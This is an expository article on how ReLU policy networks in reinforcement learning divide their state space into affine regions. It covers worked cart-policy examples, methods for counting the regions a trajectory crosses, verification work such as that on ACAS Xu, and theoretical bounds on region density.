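# The geometry of ReLU policy networks along the trajectories agents visit

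## How a ReLU policy divides its state space

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. For a walking robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and velocities, and the action a list of motor torques. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, uses "state" for a complete description of the world and "observation" for what the agent sees, but researchers often write "state" for both.

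A policy is the rule that maps the state an agent observes to an action. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through in one episode, or attempt at the task. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward along the agent's trajectories. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) motivates learning policies by noting that they are very hard for engineers to write by hand. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers, and people usually treat it as a black box. But for ReLU networks, a very common kind, we can write down exactly what the policy does around any given state.

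### From switches to affine rules

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result z if it is positive and zero otherwise, which is written ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" when its output is positive and "off" when its output is zero. Units that receive the same inputs form a layer, and each layer feeds the next. The final output layer takes weighted sums without any ReLU, and the layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) describes the standard policy network in deep reinforcement learning as two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units each. Some policies use a smooth function instead, such as the sample code in OpenAI's introduction, which has two layers of 64 tanh units and so doesn't divide its state space into regions as a ReLU network does.

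The list of which units are on and which are off for a given state is the activation pattern. Suppose the pattern stays fixed. Each unit that is on passes its weighted sum through unchanged, and each unit that is off passes zero. The bends in the ReLU no longer matter, and what remains is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single one. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, the output at state s is

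f(s) = As + c, with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Here D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A function of this form, a linear map plus a constant, is called affine, with slope A and offset c. Each further hidden layer adds another W and D to the product. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, give the formula for any depth and point out that one forward pass is enough to compute it.

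An activation region is the set of all states that share an activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, every unit imposes one linear inequality on the state (the unit's weighted sum is either positive or not), so the region is a polytope, a solid with flat faces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) represents the pattern as a string of bits, one per unit. Flipping one bit gives the pattern on the other side of that unit's boundary, if any states have that pattern.

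Many papers use "linear region" to mean an activation region, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) distinguishes the two. An activation region has a fixed activation pattern and is always convex. A linear region is a connected piece of input space within which the slope does not change. It can be the union of several activation regions, so it need not be convex. For example, when a whole layer is off, units in earlier layers can switch without affecting the output. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) assumes that such cases do not occur. This assumption is mostly harmless, since Hanin and Rolnick prove that for typical weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions.

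### A policy with three hidden units

A very small network shows all of this at once. Let the state be (x, v), the position and velocity of a cart on a track, and let the action be a force, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network has one hidden layer with three units:

- the position unit, ReLU(x)
- the velocity unit, ReLU(v)
- the sum unit, ReLU(x + v − 2)

The policy computes its action by doubling the sum unit's output, then subtracting the position unit's output and half the velocity unit's output. The position, velocity and sum units switch between active and inactive at the lines x = 0, v = 0 and x + v = 2, respectively, and these lines divide the plane of states into seven regions.

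| Position unit | Velocity unit | Sum unit | Region | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | x < 0, v < 0 | 0 |
| on | off | off | x > 0, v < 0, x + v < 2 | −x |
| off | on | off | x < 0, v > 0, x + v < 2 | −0.5v |
| on | on | off | x > 0, v > 0, x + v < 2 | −x − 0.5v |
| on | off | on | v < 0, x + v > 2 | x + 2v − 4 |
| off | on | on | x < 0, x + v > 2 | 2x + 1.5v − 4 |
| on | on | on | x > 0, v > 0, x + v > 2 | x + 1.5v − 4 |

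Three switches allow eight patterns, but only seven occur. The eighth would need x and v to both be negative while their sum exceeds 2, which is impossible. In *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) also find seven regions in a similar network, the most that three lines can make in a plane.

Each rule in the table follows from the formula. With all three units on, the slope is −1(1, 0) − 0.5(0, 1) + 2(1, 1) = (1, 1.5), and the offset is 2(−2) = −4. Turning a unit off removes its contribution to the slope and offset.

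Along the straight segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), the velocity stays at 1 and the velocity unit stays on. The position unit switches on at x = 0 and the sum unit at x = 1, so the segment passes through three regions. The slope of the action with respect to x is 0 before x = 0, −1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and +1 after that. The action stays at −0.5 until x = 0, falls to −1.5 at x = 1, and returns to −0.5 at x = 2, so comparing only the endpoints would miss these changes.

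The action has corners along this path but no jumps. The network is continuous, so neighbouring rules give the same action on the boundary they share.

With a single hidden layer, every boundary is a complete straight line or, in more dimensions, a hyperplane, the flat surface that generalises a line. Boundaries from deeper layers can bend. Suppose a unit in a second hidden layer is on when the outputs of the position unit and the velocity unit add up to more than 1. Where x and v are both positive, its boundary is the diagonal x + v = 1. To the left of x = 0 the position unit outputs zero, so the boundary becomes v = 1. Below v = 0 the velocity unit outputs zero, so the boundary becomes x = 1. The result is one continuous line that bends at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where it meets boundaries from the first layer. In general, a boundary bends only where it crosses one from an earlier layer. Hanin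 and Rolnick prove this and call these surfaces "bent hyperplanes". Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, show it in a small trained classifier by drawing its boundaries layer by layer.

### Region boundaries, decision boundaries and the Jacobian

So far the action has been a number that varies continuously. Many tasks instead offer a small set of separate actions, such as the buttons of a video game. A policy for such a task works like an image classifier, as described in OpenAI's introduction. The network outputs one score per action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The preferred action is the one with the highest score. A decision boundary is a surface where the preferred action changes, so the two highest scores are equal there. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial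 Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses the same definition for classifiers and measures the robustness of a prediction by the distance from the input to this surface.

A region boundary is a surface where a hidden unit switches on or off, so the network's slope may change there. The preferred action may stay the same on both sides.

The cart example shows that an agent's preferred action can change inside a region. Suppose the agent can only push left or push right, where "left" always scores 0 and "right" scores a + 1, with a being the action from the table. The agent then prefers left wherever a is below −1. Along the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), it switches from right to left at x = 0.5 and back to right at x = 1.5. The region boundaries are at x = 0 and x = 1, and the preferred action is the same on both sides of each.

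Inside a region all the scores are affine, so the states where two of them tie form a flat surface. In the triangle where the position and velocity units are on and the sum unit is off, the cart's decision boundary is the straight line x + 0.5v = 1. This line meets the region boundary v = 0 at (1, 0). Below v = 0 the velocity unit is off, the rule is −x, and the decision boundary continues as the vertical line x = 1. The boundary between two given actions can bend only where it meets a region boundary, because the slopes of the scores change only there. With three or more actions, there can also be a corner inside a region where three scores tie, but the pieces that meet there are still flat. Woods and colleagues use this structure to explain single decisions. They take the region around a state, add the inequalities under which the chosen action scores higher than every other, and obtain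 a smaller polytope whose faces give the exact conditions for that choice.

A state's distance from the nearest region boundary is therefore a poor guide to its distance from a change of action. At (0.5, 0.9) the agent pushes right. The nearest region boundary is about 0.42 away, yet a move of 0.045 is enough to make the agent push left. At (0.9, 1) the agent pushes left. A region boundary is only 0.07 away, but the nearest state with a different preferred action is about 0.33 away, on the far side of that boundary. Croce and colleagues prove a general result that compares the distance to the nearest region boundary with the distance to the decision boundary, calculated as if the local affine rule held everywhere. If the calculated distance to the decision boundary is smaller, it is exact. If the distance to the region boundary is smaller, it is only a safe radius, meaning that no smaller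 disturbance can change the decision but a larger one might.

The Jacobian is the matrix of slopes that describes how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Inside a region it is A, as Sattelberg and colleagues observe, so a disturbance δ that stays within the region changes the output by exactly Aδ. The Jacobian measures how steep the policy is, and region boundaries mark where the steepness may change, but neither determines the other. Multiplying the three output weights of the cart policy by 100 makes the policy 100 times steeper and leaves every region where it was. Adding a fourth hidden unit with an output weight of 0.001 creates a new region boundary in the plane but hardly changes the force on the cart. In the version with two actions, multiplying both scores by 100 steepens them without moving the decision boundary, though an agent that picks actions at random according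 to their softmax probabilities would choose the higher-scoring action much more consistently.

### Continuous and discrete actions

When actions are continuous, there is usually no decision boundary. The network outputs the action itself or, in the common Gaussian policies, the average action, to which the agent adds random noise while it explores. A small disturbance affects the action through the Jacobian, and a region boundary matters because the feedback law changes there. *End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where the policy needs the law to change: swinging up a pole that hangs from a cart and then balancing it, using only a horizontal force on the cart. A controller built on a linear model suits the balancing, where the pole stays close to upright, but the swing-up takes the pole far outside the range where that model is accurate. A ReLU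 policy with one hidden layer, which can apply different affine laws in different parts of the state space, learned to do both.

Control engineers have long built controllers by hand with a separate linear law for each operating range, a method called gain scheduling. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) shows that a finite ReLU network can exactly represent any continuous policy made of finitely many affine pieces, including continuous controllers of this kind. The proof expresses the policy as a difference of two convex functions, each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. ReLU units can compute these maxima because max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).

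With discrete actions, by contrast, an agent that always picks its highest-scoring action takes the same action at every state between two decision boundaries, however many region boundaries lie in between. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, builds on this to argue that the decision boundary alone is enough to reconstruct an optimal policy that is sufficiently regular. When an agent picks discrete actions this way, the hidden regions affect its behaviour only through the shape they allow the decision boundary to take. A count of region boundaries can therefore mean rather different things for a robot with continuous actions and a video-game agent with discrete ones.

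One reason to count regions comes from *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022), which starts from the natural guess that small regions allow fine control, so training might pack regions into the parts of the state space that the agent visits most. Its experiments found only a moderate rise in density. Whether policies are more brittle where regions are dense is a separate question. A policy is brittle if a small disturbance of the state or observation causes a large loss of reward or a harmful change of action. Cohan and colleagues left the use of regions for safety to future work. Geometry alone does not settle the question either, since a policy with many regions can be nearly flat and one with few can be very steep. If density does give warning of brittle behaviour, it must be because of how training shapes real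 policies.

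## Counting the regions a trajectory crosses

A recorded trajectory contains one state per time step and none in between. Cohan and colleagues join successive states with straight segments and find every region boundary that each segment crosses. The count is exact for the segments, and for a small network the algebra is simple enough to do by hand.

### The line sweep

The points on the segment from state s₀ to state s₁ are s(u) = (1 − u)s₀ + us₁, where u runs from 0 to 1. A first-layer unit switches where its weighted sum (bias included) passes through zero. This sum changes at a constant rate along the segment, from p at s₀ to q at s₁, so the unit switches once, at u = p/(p − q), if p and q have opposite signs, and does not switch if they have the same sign.

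Doing this for every first-layer unit cuts the segment into pieces. Within each piece the first-layer activation pattern stays fixed, so the first layer's outputs and the second layer's weighted sums change at constant rates. The same calculation, applied to each piece, then gives the switching points of the second-layer units. A zero outside the piece does not count, because a different formula applies there. The new points cut the pieces further, and the process repeats for each deeper layer. At the end, each piece lies inside one activation region, and each cut lies on a region boundary.

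For the cart policy with three hidden units and the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1), the sweep finds the same two crossings as before. The position unit's weighted sum goes from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at u = 1/3, and the sum unit's goes from −2 to 1 and crosses zero at u = 2/3.

With a second layer, the sweep finds crossings that comparing the endpoints would miss. The second-layer unit from the earlier example is on when the outputs of the position and velocity units add up to more than 1. On the segment from (1.5, −1) to (−1, 1.5), the velocity unit switches on at u = 0.4, the position unit switches off at u = 0.6, and the sum unit stays off. Before u = 0.4, only the position unit feeds the second-layer unit, which has a weighted sum of 0.5 − 2.5u and switches off at u = 0.2. Between 0.4 and 0.6, its weighted sum stays at −0.5. After 0.6, only the velocity unit feeds it, so its weighted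 sum is 2.5u − 2 and it switches on again at u = 0.8. The segment crosses four boundaries, but the activation patterns at its two ends differ in only two units, because the second-layer unit is on at both.

### From crossings to a density

Cohan and colleagues reduce each trajectory to a few numbers:

- R_T, the region transitions: all the boundary crossings along the trajectory.
- R_U, the unique regions: how many different activation patterns occur.
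- L, the path length: the sum of the lengths of the segments, measured in the space of the network's inputs.
- N, the number of hidden units in the policy.

The region density is R_T/(N·L), which is the number of times an average hidden unit switches per unit of distance. The cart's segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1) has 2 transitions and a length of 3, and the network has 3 hidden units, so the density is 2/9, or about 0.22. The four-unit network has 4 transitions on the diagonal segment, which is about 3.54 long, so its density is about 0.28.

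Transitions and unique regions come apart when an agent retraces its steps. If the cart goes from (−1, 1) to (2, 1) and straight back, it makes 4 transitions over a length of 6 but still visits only 3 regions. The density remains 2/9. Cohan and colleagues use the difference R_T − R_U to track repeat visits, which matters for walking robots because a gait is a cycle. (The exact number of returns is one more than this difference, since a path with R_T crossings makes R_T + 1 visits.)

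### ExactLine, the general form of the sweep

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) had introduced a more general algorithm, ExactLine, three years before that work. Given a network and a segment, ExactLine returns the points that cut the segment into pieces on which the network is affine. It handles ReLU layers by the rule above. Layers that only take weighted sums, including the convolutions used for images, add no cuts. Max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest value in each small window of their inputs, add a cut wherever a different value becomes the largest. An affine map preserves proportions along a line, so a cut found deep in the network can be mapped back to a point on the original segment.

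The number of pieces stays manageable because a line has only one dimension. A first layer of m units can cut a segment at most m times, into m + 1 pieces. Each later layer of m units can cut each of those pieces at most m more times, so ℓ layers give at most (m + 1)^ℓ pieces. For the standard policy network with two layers of 256 units, the limit is 66,049 pieces, compared with 2^512 conceivable activation patterns.

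Actual counts tend to be far below the limit because most units do not change state along a given segment. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. A segment can still cross many regions. In the largest of three image classifiers, lines from a black image to a small photograph averaged about 14,000 pieces. The algorithm took over an hour on the much larger networks built for the ImageNet photo collection, mainly because of their huge max-pooling layers. The cuts are exact except for floating-point rounding, which shifts their positions slightly.

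The same cuts help locate decision boundaries, since on each piece we can solve for the points where two scores tie. Sotoudeh and Thakur did this for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They varied only the distance to the other aircraft and found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn, in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised a weak left turn. A plot made from evenly spaced samples missed this stretch.

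### Sampling the neighbourhood of a state

A sweep along a trajectory covers only the path. A disturbance can push the agent off that path in any direction, so we may also want to know how many boundaries lie close to a given state on all sides. Counting them exactly takes a lot of computation. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, use a quick approximation that they call local complexity. They developed it for classifiers, but it does not depend on the task.

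The calculation for an input x goes as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and a small radius r.
2. Place two points on each direction, at distance r on either side of x. These 2P points form a frame around x.
3. Pass all the points through the first layer, and count the units whose weighted sum is positive at some points of the frame and negative at others.
4. Pass the outputs on to the next layer, count again, and continue to the last layer.

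Humayun and colleagues mostly use 25 directions, which give 50 points, and a radius of 0.005. The method is fast. With an 18-layer image network, it took about 28 seconds to process 1,000 images on one graphics processor.

In the first layer, the count is exact for the neighbourhood that the frame encloses. First-layer boundaries are flat, so they can pass between the points of the frame only if some points lie on each side. Deeper boundaries bend, so the count can be wrong. In the cart example, the two ends of the diagonal segment form a frame with a single direction, centred on (0.25, 0.25). The position and velocity units each change sign between the two ends, so the method counts them. The second-layer unit is on at both ends, so the method leaves it out, although its boundary crosses the segment twice.

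This error shrinks with the radius, because a smaller frame contains fewer bends. To find how small the radius had to be, Humayun and colleagues measured how much the successive layers of a trained image network distorted the frames around 1,000 training images. The distortion stayed low for radii up to 0.014, but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger radii. That threshold applies to one network and one scaling of the inputs, so it would need to be measured again for a policy.

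The method also counts units rather than regions, and the same number of boundaries can enclose few regions or many, depending on how they intersect. It covers only P directions. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so a frame with 25 directions covers a thin slice, and the method misses a boundary that passes close to x but runs nearly parallel to that slice. On an untrained network with 784 inputs, the count levelled off as Humayun and colleagues added directions, which suggests that a modest number is enough to compare one input with another, though not to give an absolute count.

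The researchers checked the method on trained networks using SplineCam, their earlier tool for computing the exact regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space. SplineCam traces each unit's boundary across the slice, and together the boundaries outline every region. For a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the exact and approximate counts followed a similar course at 20 points during training. The approximation therefore seems good enough to follow changes over time, at least at the radius of 0.001 used in that comparison. SplineCam can handle crowded slices, including one square slice with 123,156 regions in a network of depth four with layers of 200 units.

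### Enumerating every region

The most complete method is to list all the regions in some part of the state space, each with its affine rule. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, do this by moving from each region to its neighbours. They start from any state, read off its activation pattern and write down one linear inequality per hidden unit. Many of these inequalities are redundant, meaning the others already imply them. To test an inequality, they remove it and maximise its left-hand side subject to the others. This is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solvers. If the maximum does not exceed the inequality's limit, the inequality is redundant. Each remaining inequality defines a face of the region, with a neighbouring region on the other side.

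In the cart policy, suppose we start at (−1, 1), where only the velocity unit is on. The inequalities are x < 0, v > 0 and x + v < 2. All three are faces, so the region has three neighbours. In one of them all units are off, and the inequalities are x < 0, v < 0 and x + v < 2. The last is redundant, so this region has only two faces, and the march does not test a crossing into the impossible eighth pattern. The march continues from neighbour to neighbour and stops once it has found all seven regions.

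Crossing a face usually switches one unit, but several units can share a face. For example, a second-layer unit with no bias whose only input is the position unit's output switches together with the position unit at x = 0. Vincent and Schwager prove that only units whose boundary coincides with a face can change there, so the algorithm only has to reconsider those units. Since the regions connect through their faces, the algorithm can reach all of them by moving from one region to the next.

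A region-by-region search can stop as soon as it finds a fault. Vincent and Schwager checked whether four of the ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, would wrongly advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For two networks that had this fault, they found an example in 0.01 seconds, while three competing methods took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. For the two networks without it, the search had to cover the whole set of relevant inputs, which took 20 and 32 seconds, and one competing method was about twice as fast.

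### What enumeration can prove about a controller

Listing the regions of a policy shows what the agent would do in each state, but working out where the agent ends up also requires a model of how the environment responds. If this model is a ReLU network too, it and the policy combine into one ReLU network that maps each state to the next. Vincent and Schwager enumerate the regions of this combined network.

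In a region where the system moves from state x to Cx + d, solving Cx + d = x gives a candidate fixed point, a state that the system never leaves once it is there. The candidate is a real fixed point only if it lies inside the region. It is stable if every eigenvalue of C is smaller than 1 in magnitude, because small deviations then die out. Starting from a small set around a stable fixed point, one can compute all the states that lead into the set in one step, then all those that lead into the enlarged set, and so on. The states found this way form a region of attraction, a set in which every state provably converges to the fixed point.

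Vincent and Schwager's largest example is an aircraft that uses camera images to steer along the centreline of a runway. Its state has only two numbers, the distance from the centreline and the error in heading. The combined network, which includes learned models of the camera image and of the aircraft's motion, had 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours. They describe this as about a hundred times more regions than in earlier work of this kind. They found two stable fixed points and a region of attraction for each. The proof is about the learned models, so it applies to a real aircraft only as far as the models are accurate.

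Looking T steps ahead increases the number of regions, because it amounts to running T copies of the network in a row. The learned one-step model of a simple oscillator had 248 regions, and ten steps of it had 33,946.

### Recent work on exact regions

Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, turn a trained policy into an equivalent decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one unit is on, and each leaf holds a region with its affine rule. They use linear programs to remove the branches that no state can reach, then draw a graph whose edges link neighbouring regions. For Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must reach the top of a hill, they trace one trajectory across this graph to see which rules the agent used, in order.

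They also score each edge by how much the affine rule changes across it, which a plain count of transitions leaves out. The score is based on the angle between the two sets of coefficients but ignores sign, so a complete reversal of the rule, say from −x to x, gets the same score as no change at all. Anyone using the score to look for abrupt behaviour would need to fix this first.

Their second policy, which controlled the voltage in a simulated power grid, had just two regions, and almost all the simulated states fell into one of them. Apart from some fixed processing of its outputs, the network was in effect a single affine rule. A trajectory under this policy would have a density close to zero, however well or badly it controlled the voltage.

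*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that with d inputs a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, however wide or deep the network is. (The seven regions of the cart policy have 18/7, or about 2.6, on average, and the limit is 4.) So enumeration takes a lot of computation because there are so many regions, not because each has many faces. The paper also proves that, in a network with ℓ layers of at most m units, any region can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, regardless of the number of inputs. A straight line between the two regions stays within this bound, by the same count of cuts as for ExactLine. In the paper's experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more neighbours than empty ones.

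To explain why a policy did not choose some other action, Woods and colleagues search outwards from the region containing the current state instead of listing every region. They try activation patterns that differ in one unit, then in two, and so on, until they find a region where the policy would choose that action. They expect the search to end quickly in most cases, though in the worst case it would go through all 2^n patterns of n units. They regard full enumeration as generally infeasible even for small networks. The ACAS Xu results are a limited exception, since the enumeration there covered only the situations relevant to one safety rule.

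### Why the cost depends on units that can switch

Over a limited set of states, many hidden units are always on or always off, so their behaviour is already affine and they add no difficulty. The difficulty comes from the units that can switch somewhere in the set, because k such units can produce up to 2^k patterns.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute the exact set of states that a system can reach after a number of steps, or the exact set from which it can reach a target. Both the controller and the environment model are recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Their representation has one extra binary variable for each unit that can switch and none for the other units. Each further time step adds a new set of these variables.

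To limit the computation, Zhang and Xu set a maximum number of two-valued variables. If there are too many, they replace the ReLU of some units with a triangle that contains its graph. They rank the units by the area of this triangle, which is |α|β/2 when the unit's weighted sum ranges from a negative value α to a positive value β. The computed set then contains every state the system can reach, but it may also contain others. A proof that this larger set is safe therefore still holds for the system, though an unsafe state in the set may be one the system can't reach.

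A line sweep avoids this growth because crossings on a line come in order. If 100 first-layer units switch along a segment, they cut it into 101 pieces. In a plane, 100 lines can make 5,051 regions. Cohan and colleagues studied a simulated running robot with 17 inputs, and in 17 dimensions 100 flat boundaries can make about 8 × 10^18 regions.

| Method | What it covers | Exact? | What drives the cost | Reported size |
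| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line sweep and ExactLine | A straight segment | Yes, apart from rounding | Crossings on the segment | Over 60,000 units, often in seconds |
| Sampled local complexity | A small frame around one input | Only in the first layer | 2P passes through the network per input | An 18-layer image network, 1,000 images in 28 seconds |
| SplineCam | A two-dimensional slice | Yes | Regions in the slice | 123,156 regions in one slice |
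| Reachable Polyhedral Marching | A chosen part of the state space | Yes, apart from rounding | All regions in that part, with many linear programs for each | 300 units with five inputs; 93,298 regions with two inputs, in 44 hours |

The line sweep is the natural choice for following a policy through training because it is exact and takes little compute. Full enumeration suits small controllers when someone needs a proof. Sampled local complexity falls between these two, and is the only one of the four methods that quickly gives a rough picture of what surrounds a state in a large network.

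### Choices that change the answer

Even when transitions are counted exactly, region density depends on the units of measurement, because its denominator includes a length. If we record the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres and rescale the weights so that every action stays the same, the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1) still has two transitions, but its length grows from 3 to 300 and the density falls from 2/9 to 2/900. Many training programs, including the one Cohan and colleagues used, rescale each observation using a running average of those seen so far. The scale then shifts during training, so the same physical motion may have different lengths early and late. Cohan and colleagues note that leaving out this step might change how transitions and densities develop. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable, because a length that mixes angles, speeds and positions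 has no common meaning across robots.

The density also depends on the time step. Suppose the cart moves right and then back, passing through (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 0.2) and (−0.5, −1). If we record all three states, the path has 3 transitions over a length of about 2.84, and the density is 0.35. If we drop the middle state, the path becomes a straight line on which only the velocity unit switches. It then has 1 transition over a length of 2, so recording the same motion half as often roughly halves the density, to 0.17.

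The straight segments also pass through states that the agent never visited. If the cart went from (−1, 1) to (2, 1) in one time step, the agent applied the rule −0.5v at the first state and x + 1.5v − 4 at the second. It never applied the rule −x − 0.5v that holds in between, yet that rule's region accounts for one of the two transitions. Cohan and colleagues include such regions deliberately. This is reasonable when steps are short and motion is smooth. It is harder to defend when a foot strikes the ground and joint velocities jump, or when the input is a video frame, because a point halfway between two frames is a blend that the game may never show. Comparing only the patterns at visited states would avoid the problem, but it would measure how often the agent changes its rule rather than how finely the network divides the space that the agent moves through.

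Dividing by the number of hidden units is meant to make large and small networks comparable, but it assumes that transitions grow in proportion to units. If we give the cart policy three more units that are off in every state, its behaviour and regions stay the same, but the density drops from 2/9 to 1/9. A trained network with many such units would look sparse for the same reason, so it is safer to report the raw number of transitions and the path length alongside the density.

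Cohan and colleagues report the mean density over a whole trajectory and suggest also looking at the distribution. The distribution could matter a great deal for brittleness, because an agent might cross most of its boundaries in a few critical moments and hardly any during the rest of the episode. The sweep already yields the position of each crossing, so calculating a density for every time step would take almost no extra computation.

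## What the mathematics says about region density

We need a reference point to interpret a measured density. Theory provides two, the maximum number of regions that a network of a given shape can have and the average number it has when its weights are random. The maximum is far larger than the average.

### The most regions a network can have

A network with N hidden units has 2^N possible activation patterns, so it has at most 2^N regions. With a single hidden layer, the maximum is usually much lower because each unit's boundary is flat. N flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d) regions, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from N. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

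Depth raises the maximum dramatically. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explain this through folding. Take a network whose only input is a number x between 0 and 1, with two units per layer. From the first layer's outputs we can form

y = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. The effect is like folding a strip of paper in half, because x and 1 − x end up at the same y. Whatever the next layer does to y therefore happens twice, once in each half of the strip. If the next layer folds again there are four pieces, and ten layers make 1,024 pieces out of only 20 units. A single layer of 20 units can make at most 21. Measured as a region density, the deep network has 1,023 transitions on a path of length 1, or about 51 per unit, and the single layer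 has at most 1 per unit.

Montúfar and colleagues generalise this to d inputs. In a network with L layers of n units each, every layer except the last can multiply the number of regions by about (n/d)^d, so the maximum grows exponentially with depth.

These constructions are delicate. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) took a similar network, whose graph is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases. Most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that networks close enough to one with many regions also have many regions, because every region has some volume and so survives a small enough change to the weights. But "small enough" can mean far less than 0.1. Random weights could therefore produce such a network, but the chance may be tiny.

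### The average over random weights

Before training, a network's weights and biases are random, so we can calculate how many boundaries a path should cross on average. A hidden unit switches on when z, its weighted sum without the bias, rises above a threshold b, which is the bias with its sign reversed. Over a tiny step of length dt along the path, z changes by |z′|dt, where z′ is its slope in the direction of travel. The unit switches during that step only if b lies in the interval z passes through. If b has probability density ρ, the chance of this is |z′|ρ(z)dt. Adding up these chances over all units and along the whole path gives the expected number of boundary crossings.

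The main theorem of Hanin and Rolnick extends this argument to any number of dimensions. For a bounded set K of inputs, the expected area of region boundaries inside K is

Σ over units ∫ over K of E[‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)) · g(x)] dx

Here ‖∇z(x)‖ is the length of the unit's gradient, or its slope in the steepest direction. The factor g(x) is 1 if a chain of active units connects this unit to the output at x, and 0 if the unit has no influence there. "Area" means length when there are two inputs and the number of points when there is one.

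The theorem covers fully connected networks with one output. It requires the weights to have a joint probability density and the biases to have a joint density conditional on all the weights, so no weight or bias can have a positive probability of taking one exact value. A network that starts with every bias at zero violates this condition. In their later paper, Hanin and Rolnick find that zero biases only reduce the number of regions.

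To turn the formula into a prediction, we need limits on its two main ingredients. Suppose that the weights and biases are independent, that the average length of any unit's gradient is at most C_grad, and that the density of any threshold is at most C_bias. Then

expected boundary area per unit of volume ≤ 2 · C_grad · C_bias · N

Hanin and Rolnick also prove a lower bound proportional to N for ReLU networks at the start of training, so the density of boundaries there grows linearly with the number of units.

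Depth has little effect on region density because of how people choose the initial weights. The standard recipe gives each weight a variance of 2/n when the unit has n inputs, so in the first layer the squared length of a unit's gradient averages n × 2/n = 2. A unit in the second layer receives n inputs, of which about half are on, and each of those has a squared gradient length of about 2. Its own average is therefore n × 2/n × 1/2 × 2, which is also 2. Because units in every layer are equally steep on average, each adds about as many boundaries as any other, and a hundred units should produce about the same density whether they form one layer or several.

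This fails in networks that are both deep and narrow, where gradients vary widely around their average. C_grad grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. That sum is about 0.008 for the standard policy network with two layers of 256 units, but 2.5 for a network with twenty layers of eight units.

The folding network exceeds the average because its slopes double with each layer, giving a unit in layer ℓ a slope of |z′| = 2^(ℓ−1). If we draw that unit's threshold uniformly from 0 to 1 and keep the earlier layers fixed, the formula predicts 2^(ℓ−1) crossings, exactly as many as the folds produce. In general, a unit can switch many times only if its weighted sum repeatedly crosses its threshold. That requires either very steep slopes or thresholds placed precisely where smaller oscillations occur. Hanin and Rolnick consider both unlikely at the start of training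 and hard to learn by gradient descent.

Later work has made the count more precise. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that, for very wide random networks with a single input, the expected number of regions on the whole line is N + 1 plus terms that grow more slowly than N. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) derives an exact conditional formula for the expected number of switches in networks of finite width.

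The theory predicts that region density is proportional to N, which justifies dividing by N when comparing policies of different sizes. It does not fix a universal value for the density. For example, multiplying every bias by 10 stretches the whole pattern of regions tenfold, so the total number of regions stays the same but the density at any given scale falls.

Hanin and Rolnick's later paper bounds the average number of regions per unit volume of the full input space by (TN)^d/d!, where T is a constant that depends on C_grad and C_bias. For a policy with d = 17 inputs and N = 512 units, setting T to 1 gives a bound of about 3 × 10^31 regions per unit volume. This is far below the 2^512 (about 10^154) conceivable patterns, but still too many regions to list. A straight line through the same space would cross only a few hundred boundaries.

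### Distance to the nearest boundary

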